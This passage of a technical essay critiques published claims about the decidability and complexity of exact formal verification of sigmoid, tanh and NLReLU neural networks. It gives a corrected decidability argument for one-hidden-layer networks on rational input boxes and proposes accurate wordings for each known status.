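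Hankala and colleagues later proved that sigmoid training is equivalent to T_exp, which is a better reason to doubt that sigmoid training belongs to ∃ℝ. Every problem in ∃ℝ is decidable, so a proof of membership would also solve Tarski's problem. This does not affect the main theorem of Abrahamsen and colleagues.

### The equivalence with Tarski's problem, without NLReLU

In their abstract, Isac and colleagues announce an equivalence with Tarski's problem for "a particular set of piecewise-smooth activation functions, including Sigmoid and tanh". The abstract of the published conference version has the same wording. The statement is literally true, since the set in Theorem 1 contains both functions. But the set also contains NLReLU, which the abstract does not mention and on which the harder half of the proof depends. Someone who reads only the abstract will probably summarise the result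 as "verifying sigmoid and tanh networks is equivalent to Tarski's problem".

Half of that summary holds, because if T_exp is decidable, then so is verification for any subset of the four functions. The other half does not follow from Theorem 1, which does not cover a verifier limited to sigmoid and tanh. Leaving out NLReLU requires a further argument, such as the one that represents numbers by their logarithms.

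The introduction claims the equivalence even more broadly, for networks with "smooth and piecewise-smooth activation functions". But x² is smooth, and verifying networks that use it is ∃ℝ-complete and therefore decidable. If the equivalence held for these networks too, Tarski's problem would already be solved. The introduction also mentions a "constructive bijection" between network queries and instances of Tarski's problem, but the proof consists of two separate translations that are not inverses of each other.

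Isac and colleagues also conclude that smooth and piecewise-linear networks differ fundamentally in how hard they are to verify. So far, the difference is in how much is known about them. If T_exp is decidable, verification is decidable for both kinds of network, and Theorem 1 gives no lower bound on the running time for either.

Theorem 1 and the paper's conclusion state the role of NLReLU correctly, but citing the abstract or the introduction instead risks misstating it.

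### Exact verification and the polynomial hierarchy

The *polynomial hierarchy* is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P, NP and coNP. The class Π₂ᴾ is on its second level, and each further level allows one more alternation between "for every" and "there exists".

In an appendix, Bournez and colleagues restate Wurm's theorem that exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard for several activation functions, then write that exact verification "falls outside the standard polynomial hierarchy". An ∃ℝ-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ, so their claim would follow from the theorem only if some problem in ∃ℝ lay outside the hierarchy. Whether one does is unknown. Schaefer and colleagues call the relationship between ∃ℝ and the hierarchy "wide open", and nobody has ruled out that ∃ℝ equals NP, which is on the hierarchy's first level.

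For polynomial activations, which the restated theorem includes, verification is in PSPACE, so a proof that it lies outside the hierarchy would also show that P ≠ PSPACE.

For the exponential function and related functions, verification may well lie outside the hierarchy and may even be undecidable, but nobody has proved either. Bournez and colleagues could have written that exact verification for these functions is ∃ℝ-hard and is not known to be in the hierarchy, or even to be decidable.

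The choice of example is also a problem. The main text gives tanh as a smooth function for which exact verification "quickly leaves classical complexity classes", but Wurm's theorem does not mention tanh or the sigmoid. The ∃ℝ-hardness does extend to both, through the argument that represents numbers by their logarithms, although the paper does not include this step.

Bournez and colleagues also write that decidability for smooth activations "rests on contested hypotheses". It is conditional, but "contested" is misleading because experts expect Schanuel's conjecture to be true. "Unproved" would be accurate. Bournez and colleagues make these remarks to explain why they chose to study verification with a tolerance, and their theorems do not depend on the remarks.

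### Verisig's theorem about one hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues state in the abstract of *Verisig* that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer. They add in the introduction that each input must lie in a given interval, and later mention "mild assumptions" on the network's parameters. The exact conditions are in Theorem 3.3.

The network has inputs y₁, …, yₚ, one layer of sigmoids with rational weights and biases bᵢ, and a linear output layer. Each input yⱼ lies between αⱼ and βⱼ. The condition on the outputs may be any first-order formula with addition, multiplication and order. By the theorem, verification is decidable if all the numbers exp(bᵢ), exp(αⱼ/d) and exp(βⱼ/d) are rational, where d is the product of the denominators of the hidden-layer weights.

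The proof removes the exponentials by a change of variables:

1. For each input, let zⱼ = exp(−yⱼ/d).
2. A neuron with weight w on this input contains the factor exp(−w·yⱼ), which equals zⱼ raised to the power d·w. This power is an integer, so each neuron's output becomes a fraction built from whole-number powers of the new variables and the constant exp(−bᵢ).
3. The interval for yⱼ becomes exp(−βⱼ/d) ≤ zⱼ ≤ exp(−αⱼ/d).
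4. The original inputs no longer appear anywhere. If all the constants are rational, what remains is a sentence of ordinary real arithmetic, which Tarski's method decides.

The method fails for a second hidden layer, because the outputs of the first layer then appear inside exponentials.

The rationality condition is very restrictive. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, exp(r) is transcendental, and therefore irrational, for every nonzero rational number r. If the biases are rational, as they are in any network stored on a computer, they must all be zero. If the limits of the input box are rational, they must all be zero too, so the box is a single point.

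Theorem 3.3 thus covers no rational box of positive width. It does not even cover the network 4·σ(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1, since exp(1) is irrational. It would apply if the inputs ranged from 0 to ln 2.

### The defence that weights can be changed slightly

Ivanov and colleagues call their assumption mild because one can satisfy it by changing the weights by an arbitrarily small amount. This is always possible because every real number has logarithms of rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. But the limits of the box, which they do not mention here, must change too. In the example, one could replace the upper limit 1 with ln 2.72, about 1.00063.

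The answer then applies to a different problem. The largest output rises from about 2.92423 to about 2.92473. If the output must stay below 2.9245, the original network is safe on its box, but the procedure reports a violation on the altered one. A smaller change would shrink the range of thresholds for which this happens but not eliminate it.

An answer for the changed network holds for the original only if its margin is larger than the effect of the change. Sampling and bounding can already settle every threshold query that has a margin. The defence therefore does not cover the boundary cases, which are the only threshold queries that need an exact method.

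Ivanov and colleagues also argue that the restriction to one hidden layer is not severe, because such networks can approximate any continuous function on a box. The same objection applies, because a shallow approximation computes a different function from the deep network, so an exact answer about it holds only approximately for the deep network.

### A proof that works for rational boxes

The claim in the abstract is still true for every rational box. The change of variables can stay, and only the last step needs a different argument.

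Each constant in the transformed query is the exponential of a rational number. Let D be a common denominator of all the numbers bᵢ, αⱼ/d and βⱼ/d, and let t = exp(1/D). Every constant is then a whole-number power of t, possibly a negative one. For example, if the weights are integers, the only bias is 1/2 and the input ranges from 0 to 1/3, then D = 6, exp(1/2) = t³ and exp(1/3) = t². The query can be decided as follows:

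1. Treat t as an unknown and multiply out any negative powers. The query becomes a formula of ordinary real arithmetic in which t is the only variable without a quantifier.
2. Use Tarski's method to remove the quantifiers. This leaves a combination of conditions of the form p(t) > 0 or p(t) = 0, where each p is a polynomial with integer coefficients.
3. If all the coefficients of p are zero, then p(t) = 0. Otherwise p(t) is not zero, because t is transcendental.
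4. For each p that is not the zero polynomial, compute t to more and more digits until the sign of p(t) is certain. This always ends, since p(t) is not zero.

Only one transcendental number appears here, so the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem excludes unexpected zeros in step 4. With logarithms of several rational numbers, as in the examples of Karimov and colleagues, excluding them would require Schanuel's conjecture.

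For the network 4·σ(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1 and the threshold 3, we substitute X₁ = exp(x₁) and X₂ = exp(x₂). Both lie between 1 and t, where t = e. The output is 4X₁/(X₁ + X₂), which is at least 3 exactly when X₁ ≥ 3X₂. Removing the quantifiers leaves the condition t − 3 ≥ 0, which is false because e is less than 3.

The method also handles boundary cases. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) always outputs 1. Because this network has one hidden layer, the method proves by algebra that its output never exceeds 1.

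The argument also covers other linear conditions on the inputs if their coefficients are rational. These become conditions on products of powers of the zⱼ, provided that d also includes the denominators of their coefficients. The argument therefore covers robustness, where two inputs must lie within a given distance of each other. Tarski's method also removes alternating quantifiers, so a program could decide, for example, whether a controller with one hidden layer can issue every command in some range. Rescaling extends the argument to tanh networks.

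Neither Ivanov and colleagues nor Isac and colleagues give this argument. It uses standard techniques, so someone may have published it elsewhere. It is impractical because the powers can be enormous. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/2²⁷, so a single weight of 0.1 leads to a power of at least 13,421,773. Tarski's method and its successors are far too slow for polynomials of that degree.

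### What "one hidden layer" leaves out

In their related-work section, Isac and colleagues cite *Verisig* for the result that verifying sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer is decidable, without mentioning the rationality condition or the box. The new argument makes omitting the rationality condition harmless, but it does not justify an unconditional statement, because the form of the query matters.

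Isac and colleagues define a query so that the property may refer to inputs and outputs together. Under that definition, one hidden layer is as general as any number of layers. For example, a network can have inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs σ(x₁) and σ(x₂). If the property requires x₂ to equal the first output, the second output is σ(σ(x₁)), which is what a network with two hidden layers computes. With more inputs and linear conditions of this kind, one can express a query about a sigmoid network of any depth. If exact verification were decidable for all one-hidden-layer queries under this definition, it would therefore be decidable for every sigmoid network, and whether it is remains an open problem.

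The argument also may not cover conditions on the inputs alone if those conditions are curved. Suppose the outputs σ(x₁) and σ(x₂) must be 2/3 and 3/4, which forces x₁ = ln 2 and x₂ = ln 3, and the inputs must also satisfy a polynomial equation q(x₁, x₂) = 0. A verifier must then determine whether q(ln 2, ln 3) is zero. No method is proved to do this for every q without assuming Schanuel's conjecture or something similar. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this in Theorem 3.3 by allowing only intervals, although their general definition of the verification problem permits curved input regions.

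A sigmoid at the output can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a classifier accepts an applicant when σ(u) ≥ 1/2, where u is the input to the output neuron. This condition is equivalent to u ≥ 0, and the argument applies. With a threshold of 0.9, the condition becomes u ≥ ln 9, so the polynomials contain both t and ln 9. Nobody has proved that no polynomial equation links these two numbers.

### One accurate sentence for each status

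A statement about smooth networks is easy to check if it specifies the activation functions, the kind of query and any conjecture it depends on. The following sentences do so and agree with the proofs.

- Undecidable: "No algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network that runs repeatedly on its own output, with no limit on the number of passes, ever reaches a given region; nobody has proved a comparable result for a single pass through a sigmoid or tanh network."
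- Open: "Nobody knows whether some algorithm correctly answers every exact verification query about sigmoid or tanh networks of arbitrary depth."
- Equivalent to an open problem: "Exact verification of networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is decidable if and only if T_exp is."
- Conditionally decidable: "If Schanuel's conjecture is true, exact verification of sigmoid and tanh networks with rational weights is decidable."
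- Decidable: "Exact verification is decidable for sigmoid and tanh networks with one hidden layer, a linear output layer and rational parameters, if the query places linear conditions on the inputs and separate polynomial conditions on the outputs, all with rational coefficients."
- Semi-decidable: "If a sigmoid network's output exceeds a rational threshold somewhere in a rational box, an algorithm can confirm this in finite time, but the same algorithm may run forever if it does not."
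- Decidable up to a tolerance: "For any tolerance δ > 0, an algorithm can answer verification queries about sigmoid networks on closed boxes correctly up to δ, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true."
- Intractable: "Verifying sigmoid and tanh networks up to a tolerance is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks; exact verification is NP-hard, and nobody has proved an upper bound on its difficulty."
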